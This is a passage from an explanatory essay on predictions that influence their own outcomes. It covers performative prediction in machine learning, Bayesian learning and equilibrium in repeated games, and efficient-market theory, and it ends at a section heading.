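If the station knows that the figure exists but not what it is, it could try to find it by announcing yesterday's outcome each day. Starting from 80%, it would announce 48%, then 60.8%, 55.7% and 57.7%. Each error is 0.4 times the size of the one before, in the opposite direction, so the announcements converge on 57.1%. If drivers reacted more strongly, with $f(p) = 1 - p$, the self-consistent forecast would be 50%, but a station that started at 80% would alternate between 80% and 20% indefinitely. So people can be perfectly predictable to a forecaster who knows how they react, while a forecaster who announces the last outcome each day never gets any closer.

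Simon's argument has had critics, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) claims to refute it. One objection is that people come in whole numbers, so a share can't vary continuously. If there are only nine drivers and $f(p) = 1-p$, announcing that four will take the bridge sends five there, and announcing five sends four. No announcement is exactly right, but these two are off by only one driver, which would be negligible in a city.

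A more serious limit is that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that this limit can arise even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

### An agent that does the opposite

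Continuity is hardest to defend when the forecast is about one person's choice. Suppose Ben likes to prove forecasters wrong. If someone announces that he will take the bridge, he takes the tunnel, and vice versa, so both possible announcements are false.

It doesn't immediately help to announce a probability. Let $p$ be the announced chance that Ben takes the bridge, and suppose he always does whatever the forecast makes less likely. Then the true probability is

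$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the announced probabilities of the two roads are equal. If Ben has a fixed habit for this case, such as taking the bridge, then $f(0.5) = 1$ and no announcement is correct, because $f$ jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through 0.5.

But an announcement of 50% gives Ben no reason to prefer either road. If he tosses a fair coin whenever he is indifferent, then $f(0.5) = 0.5$ and the forecast is true. Letting him choose either road with any probability when he is indifferent fills the gap in the graph of $f$, so the graph must meet the diagonal, where $f(p) = p$. John Nash used the same idea to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomise.

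Ordinary drivers can behave like Ben without meaning to be difficult. Suppose the bridge and the tunnel are equally fast when each carries half the traffic, and every driver takes whichever road would be faster if the forecast were right. If the station announces that 51% will take the bridge, everyone takes the tunnel. The more reliably drivers choose the faster road, the more abruptly they react to the forecast. Only a forecast of 50% can come true, but it gives drivers no reason to prefer either road, and it comes true only if half of them still take each one.

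A stubborn enough contrarian can make even this forecast false. Ben, as described, wants to do the unexpected thing, and at 50% neither choice is unexpected. But if he instead wants to make the announced probability false, he can take the bridge every time he hears 50%, and any forecast of his actions or his strategy will be false once it is announced.

### A theory of play that everyone knows

People playing a game may know the theory that predicts how rational players will play it. Suppose the theory predicts a strategy for each player, and everyone knows the theory and expects the others to follow it. If Ana's predicted strategy is not a best response to Ben's, she can do better by choosing another. The theory is then wrong about her, unless she doesn't act in her own interest. So a theory of rational play can be both widely known and true only if it predicts a Nash equilibrium.

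Ana and Ben both lose time on the drive home from the stadium if they choose the same road. A theory that predicts both will take the bridge fails once they read it, because each would switch to the tunnel. A theory that predicts Ana will take the bridge and Ben the tunnel passes, and so does one that predicts both will toss a fair coin, since both roads are then equally fast on average. For Holmes and Moriarty, any theory that names a station for each man fails, because one of them would want to go elsewhere. The only theory that passes has each man choose between the two stations with odds of 0.4 and 0.6.

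The argument rules out some theories but gives no basis for choosing among the rest. It also assumes that everyone knows and trusts the same theory, so it doesn't show that players without a shared theory would reach an equilibrium on their own.

In Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, an algorithm rather than a theory predicts play. It publishes a prediction before every round, and each player chooses an action based on it. The algorithm is weakly calibrated, which roughly means that events it predicts with 60% probability happen about 60% of the time. Kakade and Foster proved that the predictions are frequently close to some Nash equilibrium, though nobody has to work out an equilibrium in advance. They also proved that the overall frequencies of play approach a mixture of equilibria.

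### Predictions the agent works out for itself

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that a forecaster cannot always avoid these problems by keeping the prediction secret. He considered a person who badly wants to avoid being predicted, whom he called contrapredictive.

Such a person could pick at random. With $n$ options, a forecaster would then guess right one time in $n$. Scriven thought the person could do better by working out what the forecaster will predict and then doing something else, which he can do if he knows everything the forecaster knows and can calculate equally well.

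For the proof, suppose the forecaster's information implies that the person will choose a particular option. The person has the same information, so he reaches the same conclusion and picks another option, which makes the conclusion false. So the forecaster's information either implies something false or implies no prediction at all. Scriven thought this went beyond the familiar problem of announcing forecasts. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. He allowed an exception for a forecaster who has information that the person doesn't know about.

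Scriven also considered whether the forecaster could work out his prediction and then reverse it. This fails because the person can copy the reversal too. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, agreed that however many times the forecaster changes his mind, the person can work out his final answer and defy it. They objected instead to Scriven's assumption that both sides could finish their calculations.

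A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose that, to predict the person, the forecaster has to trace every step of the person's reasoning and then take one more step. To copy the forecaster, the person has to trace every step of the forecaster's reasoning and take one more. If the forecaster takes $F$ steps and the person takes $C$, they both finish only if

$$F \ge C + 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C \ge F + 1$$

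which is impossible. If the forecaster can do more steps, he finishes and predicts the person correctly. If the person can do more, the forecaster runs out of time and has to guess. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that real cases would let both finish, and took Scriven's conclusion as a good reason to doubt it.

Lewis and Richardson replied to Scriven that for any forecaster there could be a person who escapes him, and for any person there could be a forecaster who predicts him. Scriven needed a single person who could escape every forecaster. Lewis and Richardson considered giving the person unlimited time, but a forecaster could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever finish. On their account, whether the prediction succeeds depends on how much each side can compute, as it does with Deep Blue.

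The extra computing power helps only if the forecaster can keep the result to himself. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes green if fed the prediction "red", and red if fed "green". Anyone who can write a simple program can build one. The forecaster can't give the box a correct prediction, however fast he is and however much he knows about it. A bystander who overhears the prediction can tell which light will flash.

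The box is a puzzle for anyone who believes that the laws of physics fix the future. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle in the universe, and so could foresee everything. Such an intelligence ought to be able to predict the box, but the box makes any prediction it receives false. Ismael answers that nothing inside the universe can collect all the information Laplace imagined, since something it hasn't observed could always affect what happens next. Ismael adds that the prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so the forecaster would have to predict his own prediction before making it.

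She also points out that the same feedback can guarantee success. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays is correct, whereas no announcement about the box with the lights can be. The forecaster's intelligence makes no difference in either case.

### Forecasting systems that change what they forecast

Machine-learning models now raise the same problem on a large scale. When a company uses a model trained on past data to make decisions, people respond to those decisions, and the next batch of data looks different. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A later paper, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which leads to drastic public health measures and so looks wrong afterwards.

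Let $\theta$ stand for a model, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from using it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's error on a case $z$. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases it produced itself:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the cases that it would itself produce:

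$$\theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The two formulas differ only in the distribution. A company can check whether its model is stable using only the data it already has, but to find the optimal model, it needs to know what would have happened if it had used a different one. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes this as a counterfactual question.

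The radio station's forecast of 57.1% is stable. Now score the station on each driver, giving 1 for a driver who takes the bridge and 0 for one who doesn't, and take the average squared difference from the forecast. If it announces $p$, its average error is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))p^2 = 0.8 - 2p + 1.8p^2$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.556$, when 57.8% of drivers take the bridge, so the best-scoring forecast is slightly too low. The station's low forecast pushes traffic further from an even split, which makes each driver easier to predict. The gain is tiny here, 0.2444 against 0.2449 for an accurate forecast, but it can be much larger.

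Suppose an agency publishes the probability that each of many similar banks will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money from banks with a high published probability. If the agency announces $p$, the share of banks that fail is $0.1 + 0.8p$.

| Announced chance of failure | Banks that fail | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
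| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

If the agency starts at 90% and keeps updating to match the latest failure rate, it announces 82%, then 76%, then 70%, and eventually settles at 50%. The 50% forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher error than any other forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, in which retraining leads to the worst possible model when people's reaction is neither weak nor overwhelming. In the bank example, this happens when a one-point change in the forecast moves the failure rate by more than half a point but less than one.

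The two best-scoring forecasts, 0% and 100%, are equally accurate, but nine in ten banks survive after a 0% forecast and only one in ten after a 100% forecast. An agency that cares only about its score has no reason to prefer the 0% forecast. Perdomo therefore argues that forecasters who influence events need to reconsider what they want a good forecast to achieve.

This also weakens the case for proper scoring rules, which are sure to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, yet it rewards the radio station for announcing 55.6%. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study this problem for an AI system whose answers to questions about the future can influence events. Their remedy, the stop-gradient, is to train the system as if its answers didn't affect the outcome. At each step the radio station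 would compare $p$ with the observed share $f(p)$, ignoring that a different $p$ would have changed that share. It would stop adjusting only where $p = f(p)$.

Most of this work assumes that people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that this assumption replaces a model of what people want. Drivers who all rush to the faster road violate it, and so does Ben. Perdomo drops the assumption by letting the forecaster randomise. When the forecast affects only the outcome, he shows how to use observed data to build a forecaster whose predictions pass a set of accuracy tests chosen in advance, even if outcomes jump when the forecast changes. The errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes observed.

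For example, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day and announces either a 49% or a 51% chance that Ben will take the bridge. Ben takes the bridge whenever he hears 49% and the tunnel whenever he hears 51%. Over many days he takes the bridge about half the time, and the forecasts average about 50%. Any test that treats 49% and 51% as nearly the same will find the forecasts accurate. But someone who notices the difference can use each day's announcement to predict Ben's route.

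## Whether rational players can learn to predict each other

A theory that every player knows and believes can be right only if it predicts a Nash equilibrium, but most players have no shared theory. They have to predict an opponent's actions from the opponent's past play, while the opponent does the same to them. Many economists hoped that rational players who met often enough would learn to predict each other, which would give a reason to expect equilibrium play.

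### A grain of truth

In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives the odds of each action after every possible history. "Always take the bridge" is a strategy, and so is "take the road Ben took yesterday". *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game without end. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies. They update it by Bayes' rule after every round and always play a best response to it. If each player's belief gives some weight, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy (a "grain of truth"), their forecasts become accurate in the long run.

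Suppose Ana always takes the bridge. Ben thinks there is a 99% chance that she tosses a fair coin every morning and a 1% chance that she always takes the bridge. After he has seen her take the bridge $n$ times in a row, the probability he gives to the truth is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5^n}$$

This is 56% after seven mornings and 99.4% after fourteen.

The argument works for any strategy Ana might use, as long as Ben gives it a weight of 1%. He then gives every sequence of her choices at least 1% of the probability that someone who knew her strategy would give it. His total log loss exceeds that person's by at most $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, no matter how many mornings he forecasts. Over thousands of mornings, the average excess per morning is negligible.

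Once both players' forecasts are nearly correct, each is playing a best response to roughly what the other will do. Kalai and Lehrer showed that play then comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The players may still be wrong about how an opponent would react to moves that nobody makes.

### Why the grain of truth is hard to have

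No forecasting rule can learn to predict everyone, because a contrarian can always choose the action the rule rates least likely. Ben's belief therefore has to exclude some strategies, and the theorem helps him only if Ana's strategy isn't one of them.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two rational players each consider the other's real strategy possible. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. In any one round, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some date (possibly never reached) or until someone defects, and will then defect for good. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each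 player's real strategy is one the other thought possible. But if each also thinks the other might play tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy that neither had considered.

Nachbar (1996) argued in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this problem is widespread. In his example, two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each believes the other is always showing heads, always showing tails, or tossing a fair coin. Each could learn to predict any of these three strategies. But a player who expects to learn should use what she learns, for example by watching her opponent's first move and then always playing the reply that beats it, and that strategy is not one of the three her opponent considers possible.

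Suppose Ana and Ben both play this way and both open with heads. Ana wins if the pennies match, and Ben wins if they differ. After the first round, Ana keeps showing heads and Ben switches to tails, so Ben wins every later round. Ana has seen Ben show heads once and then only tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so she is certain that he is tossing a coin. Every choice is equally good against a fair coin, so she has no reason to change and keeps losing forever.

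Adding more strategies to the list doesn't help, because the best response then becomes more complicated too. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, explains why with what he calls an evil twin. For any rule that tells Ana exactly what to show in each round, the evil twin is a rule for Ben that works out her move and shows the opposite, so Ben wins every time. If Ana can learn to predict any strategy she thinks possible, her rule can be a best response to her beliefs only if she has ruled out its twin. Otherwise she would eventually foresee her losses and change her play.

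The twin is hardly more complicated than the rule it beats, since it only copies the rule and swaps heads and tails. A player who considers one possible but not the other has a belief that happens to suit her own plan. Nachbar proved that if the players' lists of strategies are built in the same even-handed way, then in matching pennies and many other games no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy on their lists and also find a best response on them. He later extended this result to players who randomise and who accept a strategy slightly worse than the best.

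Nachbar argues that caution alone can't guarantee that players will learn to predict each other, but he doesn't claim that learning must fail or usually will. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn each other's optimal play, not every possible strategy. He finds that this weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games, including coordination games, in which players do best by fitting their actions together.

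### Pennies for prizes

Nachbar's result concerns which beliefs players can have. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion without restricting beliefs. In their example, Ana and Ben play matching pennies once a day for prizes. Ben buys Ana an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins don't match, Ana buys Ben a coke when she shows heads and a bag of chips when she shows tails. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it.

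If the prize were always a dollar, both would know that the equilibrium is a fair coin toss. With the snacks, the equilibrium odds depend on tastes that each player keeps private, so the players have to learn from each other's play.

Suppose Ben's coins have alternated perfectly for ten days, and the pattern points to tails tomorrow. If Ana trusts it, she will show tails for certain. But if Ben is also a good predictor, he will expect her tails and show heads, so her prediction will be wrong. The same problem arises whenever a forecast leads one player to a definite choice. The other player foresees that choice and makes a definite reply, but no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, so one player's prediction must be wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them must be randomising.

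A perfectly rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. Let $p$ be the probability Ben gives to Ana showing heads. Let $c$ and $m$ be what it costs him to buy the cone and the milkshake, and let $k$ and $h$ be what the coke and the chips are worth to him. His two options are equally good when

$$-pc + (1-p)h = pk - (1-p)m, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{h+m}{h+m+k+c}$$

If the cone costs him 2, the milkshake costs him 3, the coke is worth 1.20 and the chips are worth 1, he is indifferent between heads and tails only when $p$ is exactly 5/9, or about 0.556. If his forecast of $p$ is 0.55, heads is worth −0.65 to him and tails −0.69, so he should show heads for certain.

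Ben's forecast will almost never equal the exact figure he needs. It can depend only on his initial belief and on what has happened so far. After ten days there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories, so there are at most that many possible forecasts. His tastes can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and a random point in that range has zero probability of matching one of a million fixed points. The probability is still zero if we count every history of every finite length, because those can be numbered one by one and the points in the range can't. His tastes also can't move his forecast towards the right figure, because Ana doesn't know them and so can't act on them.

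So neither player is ever exactly indifferent, neither randomises, and every day at least one of them makes a bad prediction. The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round.

### The theorem for patient players

Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might reward or punish each other over time without randomising, and an opponent might learn to predict that. Foster and Young's theorem covers them under these conditions:

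- There are two players and finitely many actions. The game is zero-sum except that a small random amount shifts each payoff once, before play begins.
- In every equilibrium of the original zero-sum game, each player uses every action with some probability.
- Each player knows only their own shifted payoffs, and both know the distribution of the shifts.
- The players are perfectly rational, can be patient to any degree short of valuing the future as much as the present, and learn only from the actions they see.

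If the shifts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player is certain never to learn to predict, and play is certain not to come close to equilibrium. This holds whatever the players' initial beliefs and learning rules. The test of prediction is also lenient. Players only have to forecast the probabilities of their opponent's next action, and they can make any number of bad forecasts as long as their average squared error shrinks to zero.

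The proof starts from the assumption that both players forecast well for a long stretch. Each can roughly break even by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so neither can expect to do much better than break even. If Ana were now nearly certain to show heads, Ben would foresee it, win today's round, toss coins from tomorrow on and end up clearly ahead. So both must randomise on every day of the stretch.

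To randomise for that long, Ana must be indifferent between showing heads on all those days and showing tails on all of them. If the stretch is long enough, raising the value of both of her heads outcomes by the same tiny amount always makes the heads plan more attractive relative to the tails plan. So at most one amount makes the two plans equally good, and the chance that her tastes match it is zero.

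### What an onlooker can still predict

The theorem is about what the players can predict, but an onlooker might still find regularities in their long-run averages. Foster and Young's example is fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player assumes the opponent will choose each action as often as in the past and plays a best response. In games like matching pennies, the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium odds, although the players may never randomise. An onlooker could forecast the share of heads over the next thousand rounds well, even while Ana and Ben kept misjudging each other's next move.

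The result also depends on perfect rationality. In the example above, Ben stops randomising for a gain of 0.04, and he would do the same for a gain of a billionth, which real players don't notice.

### Players who settle for nearly the best

A player who accepts a strategy slightly worse than the best can randomise without being exactly indifferent. If Ben tossed a fair coin instead of showing heads, his average payoff would fall by 0.02. Foster and Young used this freedom in their 2003 paper *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Their players hold a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, play nearly a best response to it and frequently test it against the opponent's recent actions. When the hypothesis fails a test, they adopt a new one. Foster and Young showed that with suitable tests, players stay close to an equilibrium of the repeated game most of the time.

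Nachbar showed that his objection applies to nearly optimal players too, so near-optimal play alone would not get around it. Hypothesis testing matters because a player who rejects a failed hypothesis can try one they had never considered, while updating by Bayes' rule never adds weight to a strategy that started with none.

Foster and Young require a forecast close to the opponent's true odds in nearly every round. A less demanding approach is to use calibrated forecasts, like those of Kakade and Foster's algorithm, which only have to be right on average. If Ben alternates between bridge and tunnel, a daily forecast of 50% for each is calibrated, although it is 50 points off every time.

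Suppose Ana plays best responses to calibrated forecasts of Ben's route. On each day she took the bridge, the forecast made it her best choice. Because the forecasts match what Ben did on average, the bridge was also her best response to his actual choices over those days. If the same holds for Ben, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it if the others follow it. For example, a loudspeaker at the stadium could send Ana to one road and Ben to the other, based on a coin toss. Both would get home in 20 minutes every time, compared with an average of 25 if each tossed a separate coin.

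Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that calibrated learning leads the long-run frequencies of play to correlated equilibrium. The players need no outside signal, because the history of play they have both seen can serve as one. An onlooker can then predict how often each pair of actions will occur in the long run, provided the game has only one correlated equilibrium or the onlooker knows which one the players are approaching.

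### Programs that can ask about each other

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, for the same reason that Scriven's forecaster and the person defying him can't both finish. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this problem with an imaginary oracle, a device that answers questions a program can't work out for itself. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program would output 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

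Because the oracle can answer at random, it can handle a program that, like Ben the contrarian, queries the oracle about which output the program is more likely to give and then gives the other. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program gives each output half the time, so the rules allow either answer.

Leike and colleagues used this to build a class of strategies with a grain of truth. The class contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable strategies. It also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. To choose between two actions worth $V_1$ and $V_2$, on a scale from 0 to 1, a player sets up a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(V_1 - V_2 + 1)$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than a half. The answer identifies the better action or, if the two tie, picks one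 at random, so the players' randomising comes from the oracle's tie-breaking.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, and supplied a proof. In a repeated game with known rules, players who start with a suitable belief over this class and always play best responses converge to an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about the future, they end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. When players don't know the rules, best responses are not enough, because a player may never try an action that seems dangerous and so never learn that it was safe. Players do converge if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to their current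 beliefs, acting on it for a while and then drawing again.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they don't meet all of the theorems' conditions. Nachbar assumed that whenever a player's list includes a randomised strategy, it also includes a deterministic one that picks only actions the randomised one might pick. The oracle class lacks such a deterministic strategy for some of its strategies. Foster and Young shifted the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, most of which no program can compute, even with this oracle. Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute, and the oracle's influence on the players' beliefs can make two actions exactly equal in value.

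No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that a program can produce guesses that converge on an oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close the guesses are at any given time. A bigger difficulty is that all the players must consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to justify, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The shared oracle fixes in advance how every tie and every circular question is resolved, so the players start with some of the agreement they were supposed to learn.

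### Equilibria that players can't find or don't settle on

Even players with the right beliefs may not have time to reach an equilibrium. In the mid-2000s, computer scientists including Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class for which nobody knows a fast method. If players always learned their way to an equilibrium quickly, simulating them would be such a method. The proof concerns the hardest games. Many others, including two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies, can be solved quickly.

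Learning can also get stuck in a cycle. Suppose Ana and Ben drive home from the stadium every week and use fictitious play, so each takes the road that the other has used less, or the bridge if the other has used both equally. In the first week both take the bridge. In the second, each expects the other to take the bridge, so both take the tunnel. In the third the counts are equal and both take the bridge again. Each sees the other using the two roads equally often, as if by tossing a fair coin. But they choose the same road every week, so the drive takes 30 minutes instead of the 25 they would average if they really tossed coins.

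Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that in games with more actions or more players, even the separate frequencies may never settle. Nachbar finds it disturbing that play in such cases cycles in a way that is obvious to an outside analyst but not to the players. Anyone watching Ana and Ben could predict both their routes every week from the calendar alone.

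## Markets in which competition removes predictable price changes

Ana and Ben could meet on the same road every week for years, because nobody earns anything by spotting the pattern. In a stock market, an outsider who spots a pattern can trade on it. Suppose a share costs 50 every Monday and 55 every Friday. People who notice will want to buy on Mondays and sell on Fridays. Their buying raises the Monday price and their selling lowers the Friday price, until the gap is too small to be worth trading on.

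*A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* (Miller, 1979) presents the standard argument for random share prices, then questions one of its assumptions. In that argument, speculators buy before an expected rise and sell before an expected fall, so the only predictable change left is a steady upward drift that pays investors for waiting and taking risks. The resulting price resembles a self-consistent forecast, since nobody who learns it has a reason to push it up or down.

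### Samuelson's argument

The economist Paul Samuelson (1965), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, turned this idea into a theorem. In a simplified version, a share makes a single payment $X$ on some future date, and its price today is the expected payment given what traders know today:

$$P_t = E_t[X]$$

The argument then takes four steps.

1. Tomorrow traders will know more, and the price will be $P_{t+1} = E_{t+1}[X]$.
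2. Today's best forecast of tomorrow's price is therefore $E_t\big[E_{t+1}[X]\big]$, which is what traders now expect their estimate to be tomorrow.
3. This equals $E_t[X]$, their estimate today. If they expected tomorrow's news to raise their estimate on average, they should already have raised it.
4. So $E_t[P_{t+1}] = P_t$, and the expected change in price is zero.

A sequence of prices is a martingale if the expected next change is zero whatever has happened before. Price changes are then uncorrelated with earlier ones, so studying a chart of past prices doesn't improve a forecast of the next price.

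Suppose each share in a company will be worth 100 if the regulator approves its only drug on Friday and 0 if it doesn't. On Monday the company will publish trial results, which are equally likely to be good or bad. After good results the chance of approval is 80%, and after bad results it is 20%. Before Monday the chance is 50%, so the price is 50.

| Trial results | Price after Monday | Change if approved on Friday | Change if refused on Friday |
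|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | +20 (80% chance) | −80 (20% chance) |
| Bad | 20 | +80 (20% chance) | −20 (80% chance) |

After good results, the expected price change on Friday is $0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 80 = 0$, and it is also zero after bad results. If the price had risen only to 70 on Monday, a buyer would gain 30 with probability 0.8 and lose 70 with probability 0.2, an average gain of 10. Traders would therefore keep buying until the price reached 80.

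### What stays predictable

A forecaster who predicts that the price will rise on Friday after good results can be right 80% of the time and still make no money on average, if the falls are four times as large as the rises. Samuelson's theorem is about the average change, so it allows accurate forecasts of the direction.

Competition also allows accurate forecasts of the size of price changes. Everyone knows that the drug company's price will jump up or down by 30 on Monday, barely move until Friday and then jump again, typically by about 40 (the standard deviation of Friday's change). In real markets, the typical size of price changes, called volatility, is much easier to forecast than their direction, because days with large changes tend to follow one another.

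The reward for taking risks is partly predictable too. Investors who dislike the chance of losing everything might pay only 76 for the share after good results, although it pays 80 on average. They can expect to gain 4, or about 5%. Samuelson covered a simple case of this, in which the average percentage gain is constant instead of zero. But if investors become more afraid of losses in a recession, they will demand a larger reward, and a forecaster who notices the recession can predict higher average returns. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, notes that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales.

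Someone who knows nothing about medicine can also predict that a trader who relies on published news won't, on average, earn more than the normal reward for the risk taken. This outcome prediction depends on the skill of the other traders, much as an amateur's confidence about losing to Deep Blue depends on the program's skill.

### Efficient markets and how to test them

Economists call a market efficient if traders can't earn extra profits from information because prices already take it into account. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, quote a version from the economist Eugene Fama, that "at any time prices fully reflect all available information". Fama distinguished three forms according to which information counts as available:

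- In the weak form, it is the record of past prices. The pattern of cheap Mondays and dear Fridays would violate this form.
- In the semi-strong form, it is everything public. A price of 70 after good trial results would violate it, if 80 is what the share is worth to investors.
- In the strong form, it includes private information. A company scientist who could profit by buying on Sunday, before the results came out, would violate it.

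Testing any of these forms is difficult because it requires a theory of how much investors should earn for taking risks. Suppose shares like the drug company's cost 76 and pay 80 on average. If a fair reward for the risk is 5%, the market is efficient. If the fair reward is 1%, the shares are too cheap, even though their returns are the same. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem. Every test of efficiency is also a test of the theory of risk, and a failed test doesn't show which is wrong. The assumption that a person is rational is hard to refute for the same reason.

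### Why prices can't reveal everything

The cost of information limits how efficient a market can be. Suppose a trader can pay experts 1,000 to work out on Sunday whether the trial results are good, and can then trade 100 shares without moving the price. She recovers the cost only if Sunday's price is at least 10 away from what the share will be worth on Monday. If the share will be worth 80 and other informed traders have already pushed the price from 50 to 78, she makes 200 on the trade and loses 800 overall. But if everybody reasons this way and nobody pays, the price stays at 50, and a trader who did pay would make 3,000 on the trade.

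Grossman and Stiglitz modelled a market in which some traders pay a cost $c$ to learn part of what determines a share's return. The others try to infer this information from the price, since informed buying pushes the price up. They can't infer it exactly, because random changes in the supply of shares also move the price and they can't tell the two causes apart. As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it to those who don't, so the advantage of paying shrinks. The market is in equilibrium when both groups expect to do equally well.

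Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the price and the information that informed traders have paid for. In equilibrium, the share of that information that the price doesn't reveal is

$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}$$

where $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk and $n$ is the amount of variation in the return that traders can pay to learn about, divided by the amount that nobody can learn about. If $n = 1$ and $ac = 0.05$, the price leaves about 10.5% of the information unrevealed. Halving the cost lowers this to about 5.1%.

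The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula. More variation makes it harder to infer information from the price, but this makes information more valuable, so more traders pay for it. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. With no random variation, the model has no equilibrium, because if anyone pays for information, the price reveals it to everyone and paying is pointless, but if nobody pays, it is worth paying.

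Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to redefine the idea of efficient markets, not destroy it. In their model, prices reveal most information when it is cheap to acquire. Some price changes remain predictable, but only traders who pay for the information can profit from them, and on average their gains only cover its cost.

### Return predictors after publication

If a pattern in share prices is a reward for risk, it should survive publicity, because investors who read about it will dislike the risk as much as before, but if it exists because traders have overlooked something, publicity should shrink it. Checking whether patterns shrink after publicity is therefore a partial way around the joint-hypothesis problem, and McLean and Pontiff (2016) tried it on a large scale in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*

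They collected 97 characteristics of companies and their shares that 80 published studies had found to predict returns, such as a company's size or how much its share price had recently risen. For each one, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares that the characteristic favoured and selling short the fifth that it disfavoured. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls.)

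| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| The years that the original study covered | 0.582% |
| After those years but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff estimated that the returns from trading on a given stock characteristic were 26% lower after the original study's data ended, and 58% lower after publication, than during the study period. Researchers who examine many characteristics will find some that worked only by luck, which could explain the 26% drop. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, because some traders hear about a finding before publication and their trading could have caused part of the drop. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publication.

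The decline might have had other causes, such as cheaper trading over the same decades, which would also help traders remove patterns. But comparing different characteristics in the same month, which strips out any general trend, still showed a 53% decline after publication. Trading in these shares also increased after publication, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares that the studies had found to do badly.

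### Patterns that last

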